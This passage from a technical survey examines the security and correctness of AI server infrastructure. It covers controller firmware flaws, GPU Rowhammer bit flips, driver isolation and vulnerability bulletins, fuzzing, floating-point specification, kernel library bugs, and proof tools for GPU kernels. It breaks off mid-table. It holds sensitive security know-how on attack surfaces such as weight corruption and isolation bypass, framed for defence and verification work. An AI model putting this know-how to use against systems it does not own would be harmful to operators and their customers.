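- Nvidia's GB200, GB300 and B300 systems have a second controller for the GPU board. Mondoo's *CVE-2025-23337* describes a flaw through which an administrator of the server's controller could become administrator of that one as well.
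- OpenBMC, the open-source alternative, has flaws too. In IBM's version, anyone on the network could disrupt the controller's web service, which IBM's *Security Bulletin* remedies with an update. A separate flaw in the update process let an administrator run code. Lutra Security's *IBM OpenBMC Code Execution* (2026) lists restricting access and checking firmware images as workarounds.
- Ironic, a component of the OpenStack cloud software that installs systems on physical servers, lacked an access check. Users who could deploy a server could therefore send commands to its management controller, as OpenStack's *OSSA-2026-025* (2026) explains. New versions of Ironic fix this.

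The requirement for administrator access protects less than it appears to, because the MegaRAC flaw gave that access to people with no account. An intruder could then use a second flaw to make the takeover permanent. The flaw in Ironic matters most where customers rent the same whole machine one after another. Eclypsium showed in 2019 that a customer could leave altered controller firmware on a machine for the next customer.

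Operators can reduce the risk by putting management controllers on a separate network that neither customers nor ordinary workloads can reach. They can't isolate network cards this way, because the cards have to carry customer and workload traffic. Firmware fixes for network cards take the same slow route through the server maker, which sometimes doesn't supply them at all. Dell's *DSA-2026-121* (2026) supplies new firmware for ConnectX-7 and ConnectX-8 cards but refers owners of Nvidia's BlueField-2 and BlueField-3 to Nvidia.

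### Verified firmware and verified chip designs

Some of this firmware comes with proofs. According to a case study by AdaCore, which sells tools for the programming language SPARK, Nvidia began trying SPARK in 2018 and has since used it for security-critical firmware, including code that authenticates other firmware. SPARK is a subset of the language Ada that leaves out features that are hard to reason about.

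In SPARK, programmers attach contracts to their procedures. A procedure that copies a firmware image into a buffer might have the precondition that the image is no longer than the buffer. The SPARK tool turns the program and its contracts into logical formulas and passes them to automatic solvers. The solvers have to prove that every call meets the precondition and that, given the precondition, the procedure never writes outside the buffer. If a solver fails, the programmer has to correct the code or supply an intermediate fact for the proof.

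Most SPARK projects aim to prove that a program has no run-time errors, such as writing outside an array, dividing by zero or exceeding the range of a number. Such a proof rules out a large and dangerous class of flaws. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-47626* (2026) records one of these flaws, an out-of-bounds memory write, in the system firmware of Nvidia's DGX Spark, a desktop machine unrelated to the SPARK language.

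Firmware proven free of run-time errors could still do the wrong thing, such as accept an image with the wrong signature. SPARK can be used to rule this out, but that takes the extra work of writing a contract that defines which images are acceptable and proving that the code meets it. The guarantee also depends on the compiler, the solvers and any code written in other languages. Nertney and Mandakolathur name formal verification as part of the foundation of the GPU's root of trust, but do not specify which code or properties it covers. Since the firmware is closed, customers have to trust Nvidia about both the proofs and the code.

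Formal methods have a longer history in chip design. In 1994 an error in the Pentium's division circuit cost Intel $475 million, and chip makers have since used proofs heavily for arithmetic. Kaivola and colleagues (2009) described how Intel replaced much of the usual testing of the part of the Core i7 that executes instructions with formal verification. Arithmetic suits formal verification because its specification is short and exact, but nobody has a comparable specification for a whole GPU. Chip makers also rarely publish their proofs.

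### Faults that no proof about the code covers

A proof about a chip covers its design, but any manufactured copy can differ from that design. A worn or slightly defective processor may give a wrong result for certain inputs without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. Dixit and colleagues (2021) at Meta traced missing database files to one processor core that computed the whole-number part of 1.1⁵³ as 0 instead of 156. The program treated the 0 as a file's size and skipped the file.

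Few processors silently corrupt data, but a large fleet is likely to contain some that do. Hochschild and colleagues (2021) at Google reported a few faulty cores per several thousand machines. Wang and colleagues (2023) tested more than a million processors at Alibaba and found that 3.61 in 10,000 caused silent data corruption. At that rate, a company with 100,000 processors would have about 36 faulty ones.

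GPUs have the same problem. Meta's report on its Llama 3 language models (2024) covers 54 days of training on up to 16,384 H100 GPUs. Of 419 unexpected interruptions, Meta attributed six to silent data corruption, about one every nine days. The true number of corruptions may be higher, since an error that only made the model slightly worse would not have stopped the run. Operators look for faulty chips by running test calculations with known answers, and can repeat important computations on a second chip. Neither method catches every fault, because some appear only with particular data or at particular temperatures.

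Data in memory can also change by accident or through an attack. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses some rows of memory so often that the electrical disturbance flips bits in neighbouring rows, which may hold someone else's data. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) reports the first such flips on an Nvidia GPU, an RTX A6000. The attack produced only eight flips, but a single flip was enough to ruin a model.

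The reason is how computers store weights. A 16-bit floating-point number has a sign, a fraction and a five-bit exponent, and its size is proportional to 2 to the power of the exponent. Changing the exponent's top bit from 0 to 1 adds 16 to the exponent, which multiplies the number by 2¹⁶, or 65,536. A weight of 0.01 becomes about 655 and dominates the results computed from it. In the researchers' tests on image classifiers, a single flip of this kind cut accuracy from 80% to 0.1%, which is what random guessing would achieve with 1,000 categories.

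The attacker has to run a program on the same GPU as the victim, so operators who give each customer a whole GPU are not exposed to this version of the attack. The same researchers found no flips on an A100, a data-centre GPU with a different type of memory. A flip could also do worse than damage a model. GPU memory holds the tables that determine which memory each program can reach, and a well-placed flip in them would break isolation even if every line of the driver and firmware were correct.

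Error-correcting memory, which stores extra bits and repairs single-bit flips, stops the flips the researchers produced. On the A6000, it takes up 6.25% of the memory and slows models by up to 10%, and the owner has to switch it on.

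## The operating-system kernel and the GPU driver

Linux runs its drivers in the processor's privileged mode, in the same memory as the rest of the operating-system kernel. Nothing isolates the GPU driver from the code that enforces file permissions, so a memory error in the driver can give an attacker control of the whole machine. Every program that uses a GPU has to call the driver, including programs that customers supply.

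Only part of a GPU driver is privileged. *Moneta* (Jung, Jang and colleagues, 2025) describes the other part as a library that runs inside the program using the GPU, with only that program's rights. This library turns calls from CUDA or a graphics library into instructions for a particular chip. The privileged part allocates the GPU's memory and computing units and coordinates access to them. A flaw there can give an attacker full control of the system, while a flaw in the library does limited damage outside the program.

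### From a program to the GPU

A program reaches the privileged part through a device file, an entry in the file system that stands for a piece of hardware. A GPU needs many more operations than reading and writing, so its driver defines numbered requests called ioctls (short for input/output control). With each ioctl, the program passes a request number and usually the address of a data structure. The processor switches to privileged mode, and the driver's code for that number reads the structure and acts on it. Some structures point to further structures, and Jung and colleagues found three levels of them in one Nvidia request.

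A system call trace in the slides by Jung and colleagues shows how a program asks an Nvidia GPU for memory:

1. The program opens one device file for the driver as a whole and sends it an ioctl.
2. It opens a second device file, for the GPU itself, and sends an ioctl that registers one file with the other.
3. It sends the first file an ioctl that asks for memory.

The driver must then check that the program is allowed to have the memory, reserve it, and enter it in the program's GPU page table, which translates the program's addresses into physical locations. The driver returns a handle, a number the program uses to refer to the memory in later requests.

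Launching a GPU kernel usually needs no ioctl. During set-up, the driver gives the program direct access to a command queue. To launch a kernel, CUDA writes the location of the kernel's code, its arguments and the number of threads into the queue, then writes to a GPU register to signal new work. The GPU fetches the command and translates every address through the page table. Most GPU drivers let programs bypass them this way because it is much faster.

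Software and hardware divide the work here as they did on the machines Nibaldi described in 1979. Isolation depends on the driver writing the right entries when it allocates memory and removing them before it gives that memory to someone else.

### Direct memory access and the IOMMU

The input/output memory management unit (IOMMU) restricts a GPU's direct memory access to the server's main memory, because the page tables that restrict programs on the processor do not apply to it. The IOMMU sits between devices and main memory. When a device sends an address, the IOMMU looks it up in a table for that device. If the table has an entry for the address, the IOMMU translates it and allows the access. Otherwise it blocks the access.

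Jung and colleagues note that attackers could use a compromised GPU as a stepping stone to the operating-system kernel, and that an IOMMU can prevent this. The protection has several limits:

- Linux writes the IOMMU's tables, so an attacker who controls Linux can change them. Administrators can also switch the IOMMU off or let devices reach all of memory, which some do for speed.
- The limits can be wide. When an operator assigns a GPU to a virtual machine, Linux normally opens all of that virtual machine's memory to the GPU.
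- The IOMMU does not check accesses to the GPU's own memory, where the weights are. Only the GPU's page tables separate programs there.
- Some GPUs, such as Arm's Mali for phones, have a built-in IOMMU that the GPU driver controls. A flaw in the driver can then defeat the IOMMU as well.

Large models run on many servers, which constantly exchange data. Without special hardware support, the data would go from the GPU to main memory and then through Linux to the network card. With Nvidia's GPUDirect RDMA, the network card reads and writes GPU memory directly. Linux and the driver set up the connection and register the memory that the card may use, but take no part in the transfers.

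Edera's *I Looked at the GPU Stack at KubeCon* points out that this traffic bypasses the host's firewall, network policies and monitoring tools. Edera sells a product that isolates GPU drivers, but the point follows from the design. An operator who wants to detect weight theft by monitoring outgoing traffic therefore has to monitor these connections at the network card or the switch. Edera also notes that the IOMMU does not protect customers who share a GPU from each other, because it cannot stop a compromised program from reaching another customer's network buffers.

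### Open and closed parts

Nvidia began publishing the source code of its privileged driver modules in 2022. Its driver manual lists five: the main module, one for unified memory, two for displays, and nvidia-peermem, which gives network cards access to GPU memory. According to the release notes for one version, Nvidia processes the code common to the open and proprietary versions before publishing it.

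Armstrong (2024) announced in *NVIDIA Transitions Fully Towards Open-Source GPU Kernel Modules* that operators of Nvidia's newer Grace Hopper and Blackwell platforms must use the open modules. Nvidia's confidential-computing mode also requires them. Nvidia's installer contains precompiled copies, so an operator who wants to run exactly the published code has to compile it themselves.

AMD's privileged driver is part of Linux, and its developers submit changes to the same public review as other Linux code.

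| | Nvidia | AMD |
|---|---|---|
| Privileged part of the driver | source published with each release, outside Linux | open, part of Linux |
| Libraries that run in programs | closed, including CUDA | mostly open |
| GPU firmware | closed | closed |
| Interface between the two parts of the driver | can change with every release | has to keep working for existing programs |
| Size of the privileged code that Jung and colleagues tested | 925,157 lines | 225,341 lines |

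The AMD count covers a single directory, so it is far below the 6.35 million lines given earlier for the whole driver. It leaves out the display code, the generated register lists and the code behind the separate device file that AMD's AI software uses. The two sizes in the table are therefore not a fair comparison of the drivers.

Openness makes AMD's driver easier to study, but does not show that it has fewer flaws.

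### The record of flaws

Nvidia fixes driver flaws in batches and describes them in security bulletins. The October 2025 bulletin covered nine flaws, five of them rated high, according to Heise's *Malicious code gaps in Nvidia GPU drivers closed*. Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in NVIDIA Linux GPU Display Driver* (2025) lists six in the Linux driver. Nvidia's bulletin and Tenable's *NVIDIA Linux GPU Display Driver (October 2025)* (2025) together describe these six: three uses of a null pointer (an address that points to nothing), one read outside a buffer, one piece of memory freed twice, and one use-after-free, in which code keeps using memory it has freed.

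Nvidia's January 2026 bulletin covered five flaws. The May 2026 bulletin covered 14 according to TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack*, and 15 according to Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in NVIDIA GPU Display Drivers* (2026). The three bulletins cover 28 or 29 flaws in total over about eight months, including some that affect only Windows.

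The 15 flaws on Cybersecurity Help's list for May fall into four classes:

| Class | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Memory errors: access outside a buffer, use-after-free, or an overflow after a wrong number conversion | 6 |
| Timing and locking errors | 4 |
| Missing or wrong checks of permissions or input | 4 |
| Unsafe default settings | 1 |

Cybersecurity Help rates all 15 as low-severity, but TechRadar reports that most are high-severity and that the worst, a use-after-free in the Linux driver, scores 8.8 out of 10. Nearly all of them require an attacker who can already run a program on the machine. That is a real obstacle on a personal computer, but a cloud provider gives every customer this access. OSG's *HIGH NVIDIA GPU Display Drivers Multiple Vulnerabilities* (2026), an advisory for shared research computers, rated the batch high and described the Linux driver flaws as the most relevant. The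 French security company Quarkslab found that unprivileged users can send most of the driver's ioctls. Its researchers probed these by hand and found two flaws, which Nvidia fixed in October 2025.

Nvidia's bulletins repeatedly list flaws in the Virtual GPU Manager, which runs on the host and lets several virtual machines share one GPU. Nvidia reported a buffer overflow in it in July 2025, the use of an uninitialised pointer in October and a use-after-free in January 2026. A malicious virtual machine could trigger any of the three. The May list has two more memory errors in the component. Virtual machines therefore isolate customers less well when they share a GPU than when each has its own.

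### Testing drivers by fuzzing

Fuzzing, which tests software with altered inputs, finds many driver flaws. *CuFuzz* applies it to CUDA programs. Google (2024) and Arm chose fuzzing as their main method for examining the driver for Arm's Mali GPUs because the driver was so complex.

Fuzzing a GPU driver is difficult for two reasons. Most requests are valid only after a long series of earlier ones, so the driver rejects random requests before they reach any code worth testing. The driver also needs responses from a GPU, so running 128 tests at once would seem to require 128 GPUs.

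Jung and colleagues' tool, Moneta, avoids both problems. It runs a real workload in a virtual machine with a real GPU and saves the virtual machine's complete state at many points. It also records the calls that follow each point and the GPU's responses. Then it restores the saved states on a server without GPUs, where a simulated GPU responds according to the recordings. The driver resumes from the saved state, with its old handles still valid, while Moneta sends it altered ioctls.

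The researchers ran 128 copies for 24 hours on each of three drivers. They measured coverage in basic blocks, stretches of code without a branch. In Nvidia's driver, Moneta reached 17,115 blocks, compared with 7,198 when the fuzzer started without saved states or recorded calls. In AMD's driver, the improvement was much smaller, from 3,259 to 3,879.

Moneta found ten previously unknown bugs: five in Nvidia's driver, three in AMD's and two in Arm's. The researchers reproduced each one on a machine with a real GPU. Four of the Nvidia bugs appeared only when Moneta started from saved states. One of these, a write outside a buffer, needed a state that the driver had reached after 9,441 system calls. Ordinary fuzzing or a human tester would be very unlikely to get that far.

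The Nvidia tests used three consumer cards, so they could not cover features found only in data-centre GPUs, such as splitting one GPU into isolated partitions. Moneta also relies on checks compiled into the driver, which report only invalid memory accesses and operations with undefined results. If the driver mapped one program's memory into another program's GPU page table without making either kind of error, the checks would not detect it. To detect that, a tester needs a specification of which memory each program may access.

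A GPU driver can pass the official test suite for a publicly specified interface and still have bugs. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) recounts the history of GraphicsFuzz, a tool that tests how drivers handle shaders, the small programs that draw graphics. The tool found bugs in every combination of GPU and driver tested. On one phone, a bug let a malicious web page capture the contents of other browser tabs. Google later used GraphicsFuzz to find bugs in drivers that had passed the official tests for the Vulkan graphics interface, and turned those bugs into new tests.

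### What a driver in Rust would prevent

Rust is a programming language designed to prevent memory errors. Its compiler rejects code that could use memory after freeing it, and compiled programs check that array accesses stay within bounds. Nova, a driver for Nvidia GPUs written in Rust, was little more than a skeleton when it entered Linux in 2025. It supports only GPUs with a GPU System Processor (GSP), whose firmware handles much of the work of running the GPU. Linux developers could not simply adopt Nvidia's published code. *NVIDIA Surprises with Open Source GPU Kernel Modules* reported in 2022 that Nvidia had warned that the code did not follow Linux's design conventions and was not a candidate for inclusion.

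Rust would address many of the recorded bugs. If the code had been written in safe Rust, the compiler or a run-time check would have caught the six memory errors in the May 2026 list. A failed run-time check may still crash the machine, but a crash breaks none of the three properties. All ten bugs Moneta found are also of kinds that safe Rust either prevents or makes much less harmful, although this is partly because of the kinds of bugs Moneta can detect.

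Safe Rust prevents only some kinds of timing error. It stops two threads from changing the same memory without coordination and normally releases locks automatically, but a program can still check a condition and act on it after the condition has changed. Safe Rust also doesn't help with the five remaining flaws in the May list, because the compiler has no information about who should have permission to do what.

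A driver also can't be written entirely in safe Rust. To control device registers, share memory with the GPU or call the C code in the rest of Linux, programmers have to mark some code as "unsafe" and make sure themselves that it is safe, because the compiler can't.

The most serious gap is that Rust's rules cover how the CPU uses memory, but not how the GPU does. Suppose a driver frees a page of memory without removing it from a program's GPU page table. Linux then gives the page to another customer, and the first program's GPU kernels can still read it. The compiler does not detect this mistake. Rust code can make it harder to commit, for example by tying each page to a record of its GPU mappings, but someone still has to ensure that the record matches what the hardware does.

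Nova will not soon replace Nvidia's own modules on AI servers. CUDA's closed libraries work only with Nvidia modules from the same release, so Nvidia would have to adapt CUDA to Nova first.

### Why a full specification is hard to write

A proof could cover the GPU's use of memory, but it would need a specification of the driver and a model of the hardware. Nvidia has not published a complete description of how its GPUs respond to the driver. Jung and colleagues had to infer the GPU's behaviour from recordings, and their model was good enough for testing but not fully accurate. A valid proof based on such a model might not apply to the real chip.

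The interface also changes between releases. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GPUs Go Open-Source With Its Linux Graphics Drivers* reproduces Nvidia's warning that its published modules cannot run with the libraries of an earlier or later release. A specification of the ioctls in one release might therefore be wrong for the next. AMD's driver interface is more stable because Linux's developers insist that existing programs keep working, so developers may add requests but can rarely change old ones.

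Concurrency adds the most cases to a proof. Several programs can call the driver at once, while the GPU works through its queues and interrupts the processor when it finishes. If two requests each take ten steps, the steps can interleave in 184,756 ways, and a proof has to cover all of them. Timing affects testing too. Moneta replayed up to 200 recorded calls after each saved state, but fewer than a dozen helped it reach new code, because small differences in timing and other details soon made the driver depart from the recording.

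A specification for isolation alone could be much shorter. For each program c, let M(c) be the pages of memory that its GPU page table maps, O(c) the pages it owns and S(c) the pages that others have shared with it. The central requirement is then

M(c) ⊆ O(c) ∪ S(c) at all times,

or in words, a program's GPU kernels can reach only memory that the program owns or that someone has shared with it. A proof would have to show that every ioctl preserves this condition, however requests overlap. It would not have to describe how the driver sets clock speeds or schedules work.

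Even this smaller proof would depend on assumptions about the hardware. GPUs keep copies of recent address translations, so after removing an entry from the table, the driver must make the GPU discard its copy before anyone reuses the page. The proof would have to assume that the GPU discards the copy when asked and that no firmware changes the tables on its own. For an Nvidia GPU, only Nvidia can check either assumption against the design.

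## GPU runtimes, numerical libraries and compilers

A programmer can write a matrix multiplication in one line of PyTorch, but the GPU runtime, numerical libraries and compilers determine which instructions the GPU executes. A fault in any of these components can produce wrong numbers without an error message.

### From a framework call to machine code

Suppose a program multiplies a matrix A, with 64 rows and 256 columns, by a matrix B, with 256 rows and 512 columns. The result has 64 × 512 entries, and each entry is a sum of 256 products. On an Nvidia GPU, the multiplication goes through these steps:

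1. The program calls PyTorch's matrix multiplication function. PyTorch checks that the shapes fit together, that the number formats match and that both matrices are in GPU memory.
2. PyTorch normally hands the job to cuBLAS, Nvidia's library for matrix arithmetic. cuBLAS contains many ready-made GPU kernels and picks one according to the shapes, the number format and the model of GPU.
3. Alternatively, PyTorch uses a GPU kernel that a compiler has generated. Triton, for example, takes a short program in a Python-like language and translates it through several intermediate forms into PTX, a documented instruction set that no real GPU executes directly.
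4. Nvidia's assembler, ptxas, translates the PTX into machine code for one generation of GPU. It assigns values to registers and may reorder instructions. The GPU kernels in cuBLAS mostly come as finished machine code.
5. The CUDA runtime loads the machine code into GPU memory and launches it through the program's command queue.

More specialised libraries work in a similar way. *An Empirical Study of Issues in GPU Kernel Libraries for LLM Systems* (Gao, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes the process for attention, the operation a language model uses to relate each token to earlier ones. The library checks its input, looks up an implementation for that input and GPU, compiles one if none is ready, and launches it.

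*LARK* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) describes such a GPU kernel, written in about 300 lines of PTX. The kernel divides the result into 32 tiles of 16 by 64 entries and assigns each tile to a group of 32 threads. In each of 16 rounds, the threads copy 16 columns of A and 16 rows of B into a small, fast memory that they share. The GPU's tensor cores, circuits built to multiply small matrices, then multiply the copied columns and rows and add the products to running totals. After the last round, the threads write the totals to the result.

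Between rounds, every thread has to wait at a barrier until the others have finished reading. Without the barrier, a fast thread could overwrite a slab that a slower thread still needs, an error called a data race. A kernel without the barrier could still pass every test, because the threads may always happen to finish reading in time on the GPU used for testing.

Outsiders can read only some of the software involved:

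| Component | What it does | Source code |
|---|---|---|
| cuBLAS | supplies ready-made matrix multiplications | closed |
| cuDNN | supplies other neural-network operations, such as convolution | closed |
| CUTLASS | Nvidia's C++ templates for building GPU kernels | open |
| Triton | language and compiler for GPU kernels | open |
| XLA | compiler that takes a model's whole sequence of operations | open, except the part for Google's TPU chips |
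| ptxas | turns PTX into machine code | closed |
| CUDA runtime | loads and launches GPU kernels | closed |

An operator can avoid cuBLAS and cuDNN by using GPU kernels from Triton or CUTLASS, with some loss of speed, but these kernels still go through ptxas, NVIDIA's closed-source assembler. AMD's compiler is open source all the way down to machine code.

### Rounding and the order of additions

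Matrix multiplication is hard to specify, despite its one-line mathematical definition, because rounding makes the result depend on the order in which the GPU adds the products.

A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits. Around 10⁸, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are therefore 8 apart. Adding the same three numbers in two different orders gives

(10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1, but

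10⁸ + (−10⁸ + 1) = 10⁸ − 10⁸ = 0.

In the second line, the exact value of −10⁸ + 1 is −99,999,999. The nearest numbers the format can represent are −100,000,000 and −99,999,992, so the processor rounds to −100,000,000 and the 1 is lost.

A GPU splits long sums among many threads in a way that depends on the GPU kernel and the hardware. Yao, Su and colleagues (2025) note in *TAO* that vendors' kernels may legitimately reorder sums, so the same network can give slightly different outputs on different GPUs, or even across runs on the same one. A specification that required the exact mathematical result would therefore reject nearly every real program, and one that required particular output bits without saying how to compute them would reject most correct programs. A usable specification must state either an error bound or an order of operations.

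A standard bound for adding n numbers holds whatever the order:

|computed sum − exact sum| ≤ (n − 1) · 2⁻²⁴ · (|x₁| + |x₂| + … + |xₙ|).

For the three numbers above, the bound is 2 · 2⁻²⁴ · (2 · 10⁸ + 1), or about 24. Both 0 and 1 are within 24 of the exact answer, but so is 20, which neither order would give. A check based on this bound therefore won't reject a program that adds the numbers correctly, but it will accept some wrong results.

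Yao and colleagues measured how loose such worst-case bounds are. Their system, TAO, lets a customer check whether a provider really ran the agreed model. A challenger repeats the computation, and if the results differ by too much, the two sides narrow the dispute to a single operation, such as one matrix multiplication. The researchers ran four models on four kinds of GPU and recorded how much each operation's results differed. For language models, thresholds based on these measurements were 100 to 1,000 times tighter than the worst-case bounds. An attacker who altered intermediate results but stayed within the worst-case bounds could change the output in up to 2.4% of attempts on Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model. None of the attacks worked against the measured thresholds. However, the measured thresholds are not proven, and an honest provider's result on a new GPU could exceed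 them.

Fixing the order makes results exactly repeatable, but it rules out some of the fastest methods and limits which libraries an operator can use. The specification must also fix the number format. Gao and colleagues describe a user who thought CUTLASS was miscalculating because its results for 32-bit inputs differed from a reference. The CUTLASS GPU kernel had converted the inputs to TF32, which has fewer significant digits, as kernels of that type always do. The results agreed once the reference also used TF32.

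### Reported defects in GPU kernel libraries

Gao and colleagues studied user-reported faults in seven open-source libraries, including Triton, CUTLASS and FlashAttention. They collected 9,099 reports dated between December 2015 and July 2026, narrowed them to 3,181 closed reports of real failures, and sampled 300 in proportion to each library's share. Two researchers classified every report independently and agreed closely.

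| What the user saw | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The library would not install or load | 82 | 27.3% |
| The code would not compile | 73 | 24.3% |
| Crash | 63 | 21.0% |
| Wrong results | 53 | 17.7% |
| Slow operation | 23 | 7.7% |
| Hang | 6 | 2.0% |

The 53 reports of wrong results are the ones that matter most for correct computation. They include these cases:

- An attention routine in the library xFormers stored a column count in a 16-bit number. In very long inputs the count overflowed, and the routine returned values that were not numbers. In one image program, this could turn pictures black. The remedy was a wider number.
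- FlashInfer's routine for picking the next token sometimes returned tokens that were not in the model's vocabulary. It had used one variable for both the input and the output of an Nvidia routine that requires two.
- FlashAttention calculated a model's output correctly but its gradients wrongly, because it had not kept a record of which parts of the input to ignore. Gradients are the quantities that tell a training program how to change the weights, so anyone who tested only the output would have missed the fault.
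- A CUTLASS example for Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs started half as many groups of threads as it needed and left part of the product uncomputed.

Of the 300 reports, 119 were caused by the libraries' own code, 100 by unsuitable hardware or incompatible software versions, and 81 by compilers and build settings. In 46 of those 81, the compiler transformed code incorrectly. Some of these faults stopped compilation, which doesn't affect correctness, while others could change what the program computed. The study does not count the two kinds separately.

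The percentages cover only reported problems and probably understate silent errors. Users notice at once when a library fails to install, but may never notice a slightly wrong numerical result. The researchers also replaced reports whose cause nobody had established, and silent errors are often the hardest to explain. One library, bitsandbytes, accounted for 47 of the 82 installation failures. Without it, wrong results would make up about 20% of the sample.

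### Memory errors that tests do not see

In *GPU-Fuzz*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2026) varied the settings of single operations to look for faults before users found them. They argued that these settings determine which memory addresses a GPU kernel touches. Earlier tools mostly generated unusual neural networks to test compilers.

The settings have to fit together or the framework rejects them. For a convolution, which slides a small filter over an image, the output size is

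H_out = (H_in + 2P − D(K − 1) − 1) / S + 1,

where H_in is the input size, K the size of the filter, P the padding around the image, S the step between positions and D the spacing within the filter. An input of 128 with K = 5 and P, S and D all equal to 1 gives an output of 126. Two of the researchers spent about a month extracting 45 such rules for 13 operations from the documentation. A constraint solver then found settings that obeyed the rules, and the tool repeatedly ruled out earlier values to push it towards untried combinations. The tool ran each combination in PyTorch, TensorFlow and PaddlePaddle on an H100, under an Nvidia program that reports invalid memory accesses.

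It found 13 previously unknown bugs, seven of them invalid memory accesses. Five of these, all in PyTorch, corrupted memory or read the wrong data without raising an error, so only the checking program revealed them. Common causes were wrong boundary checks and miscalculating how many threads to start. The frameworks' developers had confirmed or fixed 12 of the bugs. The other was in cuSPARSE, a closed library that only Nvidia can fix.

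Such errors also threaten confidentiality, since a read outside a buffer could put one customer's data in another's answer. Li and colleagues point out that GPUs do not stop a program from writing to memory that holds instructions, so a stray write could alter the GPU kernel itself. A model's developer chooses most of the settings that triggered the bugs, and some of those settings were extreme. A chat user controls the length of the input but not the padding of a convolution, so the size calculations that depend on length deserve the most testing.

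### Anthropic's three faults in 2025

In September 2025 Anthropic published *A postmortem of three recent issues*, an account of why its Claude models had given worse answers for several weeks. The three faults overlapped, which made each harder to find:

- A routing error sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. In the worst hour, this affected 16% of that model's requests.
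- A wrong setting on servers with TPUs, Google's AI chips, sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should have been rare. Thai or Chinese characters appeared in answers to English questions.
- A fault in the XLA compiler for TPUs made the servers choose from the wrong tokens.

The compiler fault arose because the model computed next-token probabilities in a 16-bit format, but XLA was allowed to run some operations in 32 bits to save time. Two parts of the program could then disagree on which token was most probable, and the program sometimes dropped that token. Anthropic added a workaround in December 2024. In August 2025 its engineers rewrote the code to remove the mismatch and took the workaround out, believing they no longer needed it.

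This exposed a second error in XLA. To save time, the servers used an approximate method of finding the most probable tokens, and the compiled version sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The behaviour also changed with unrelated details, such as which operations ran before it and whether a debugging tool was on. Anthropic switched to an exact method and did more of the work at 32-bit precision, accepting a small loss of speed.

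Only one of the three faults was in a compiler, so a verified compiler would not have prevented the other two. Anthropic's routine evaluations did not show the decline that users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A faulty chip can cause similar symptoms, but a compiler fault affects every machine that runs the same compiled program under the same conditions.

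### Proofs about single GPU kernels

Language models now write GPU kernels faster than people can check them, and researchers have begun using language models to write the proofs too. *ProofWright* (Chatterjee, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2025) mainly proves that a GPU kernel never accesses memory outside its arrays and has no data races. A language model annotates the code with statements about which thread may access which memory, and a tool called VerCors checks them. VerCors treats access to each memory location as a permission that threads can split. A thread needs the whole permission to write to the location, but any fraction is enough to read it. The fractions for one location can never add up to more than one, so no thread can write where another is reading or writing.

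ProofWright established these two properties for up to 74% of the single-operation tasks in KernelBench, a set of GPU programming problems. For 14%, it also used the proof assistant Rocq to prove that the GPU kernel computes the right function. These were simple operations that treat each entry separately. In one generated kernel, the researchers found a data race that occurs only if the input's length is not a multiple of four. The kernel had passed its unit tests, and Nvidia's race detector had missed the error.

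LARK proves more about each GPU kernel. Its theorem states that, for every input of the given shape, the GPU kernel finishes without a fault and leaves in the output region exactly what the PyTorch reference defines, provided that all arithmetic is exact. The proof has three parts, and the proof assistant Lean checks each one:

1. No two threads conflict over memory between one barrier and the next. LARK can then model the threads as if they ran one after another.
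2. A version of the program divided into segments and loops does the same as the original list of instructions. A language model writes this version because loops are much easier to reason about.
3. The segmented version computes the same function as the PyTorch reference.

LARK verified 10 of 12 single operations, including the matrix multiplication above, with a language model called GLM 5.3 writing the proofs. With Claude Opus 5.5, it verified all five of the more complex operations tested. It also rejected all 42 GPU kernels in which the researchers had planted an error. It verified nine of ten GPU kernels adapted from widely used or public code and found a data race in the tenth. The race was harmless because the program discarded the affected value.

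The adaptations limit the last result. In nine of the ten, the researchers changed the computation, for example by treating 64-bit positions in memory as 32-bit ones, and each theorem is about the changed version. LARK also can't yet verify much of what a large AI service runs, because it rejects code that uses bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models, or the asynchronous instructions that the fastest GPU kernels for Hopper depend on.

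The theorem rests on assumptions that Lean does not check. Zhang, Nie and colleagues list eight that apply to every GPU kernel:

1. The simplifications in the model of the GPU are acceptable. These are exact arithmetic and running the threads in sequence, together with a published result that race-free threads reach the same final state in any order.
2. The Lean definition of each instruction matches what the GPU does. The researchers tested the definitions on real GPUs with random inputs. The tests caught one mistake, in which they had defined an instruction for 2ˣ as eˣ.
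3. A fixed piece of code that makes all threads on the GPU wait for each other really does so.
4. LARK may read certain rounded values as exact. It has a table of four named constants for this, and it also treats the GPU's approximate instructions as exact functions.
5. The Lean version of the PyTorch reference means the same as the original. Language models help to write this version, and LARK tests it on random inputs.
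6. The definitions of where the inputs are in memory at the start, and where to read the output at the end, are right.
7. The program that converts LARK's internal copy of the GPU kernel back into text is correct. LARK compares this text with the original, byte by byte, to make sure it has read the code properly.
8. Lean itself, its three standard axioms and the tools around it are sound.

For each task, a reader must also trust the description of the GPU kernel's arguments and thread count. This description comes from the task, not from the language model that wrote the code.

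Exact arithmetic is the largest simplification. It makes both orders of the sum in the rounding example give 1, so LARK would certify a program that returns 0. LARK leaves rounding to ordinary tests. The model also assumes unlimited memory, so the theorem does not rule out writes beyond the memory the program has allocated. ProofWright does prove that accesses stay within bounds.

The list does not include Nvidia's assembler, ptxas. LARK's theorem for the matrix multiplication is about PTX, but the GPU executes the machine code that ptxas generates from it. The tests behind the second assumption do use ptxas, but only on one operation at a time, so they would probably miss an error that arises when ptxas reorders a long program.

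TorchLean is a framework for writing and running neural networks in Lean. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) warns that a guarantee proved for exact numbers can fail once a computer rounds, so the framework also models 32-bit arithmetic. For speed, it calls GPU kernels written in CUDA, which Lean cannot inspect. TorchLean's *GPU and CUDA Boundaries* describes what this leaves unproved. For example, Lean proves that a faster way of organising attention is mathematically equal to the ordinary definition, but not that the CUDA code implements it correctly. Theorems about rounding apply to a GPU result only if the GPU's basic operations, such as addition and multiplication, match a reference bit for bit and its sums follow a fixed or documented order. The project tests its GPU kernels against CPU versions and lists what it trusts: the CUDA compiler, runtime and driver, cuBLAS and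 other Nvidia libraries, the link between Lean and outside code, the build settings and the hardware.

| | LARK | TorchLean |
|---|---|---|
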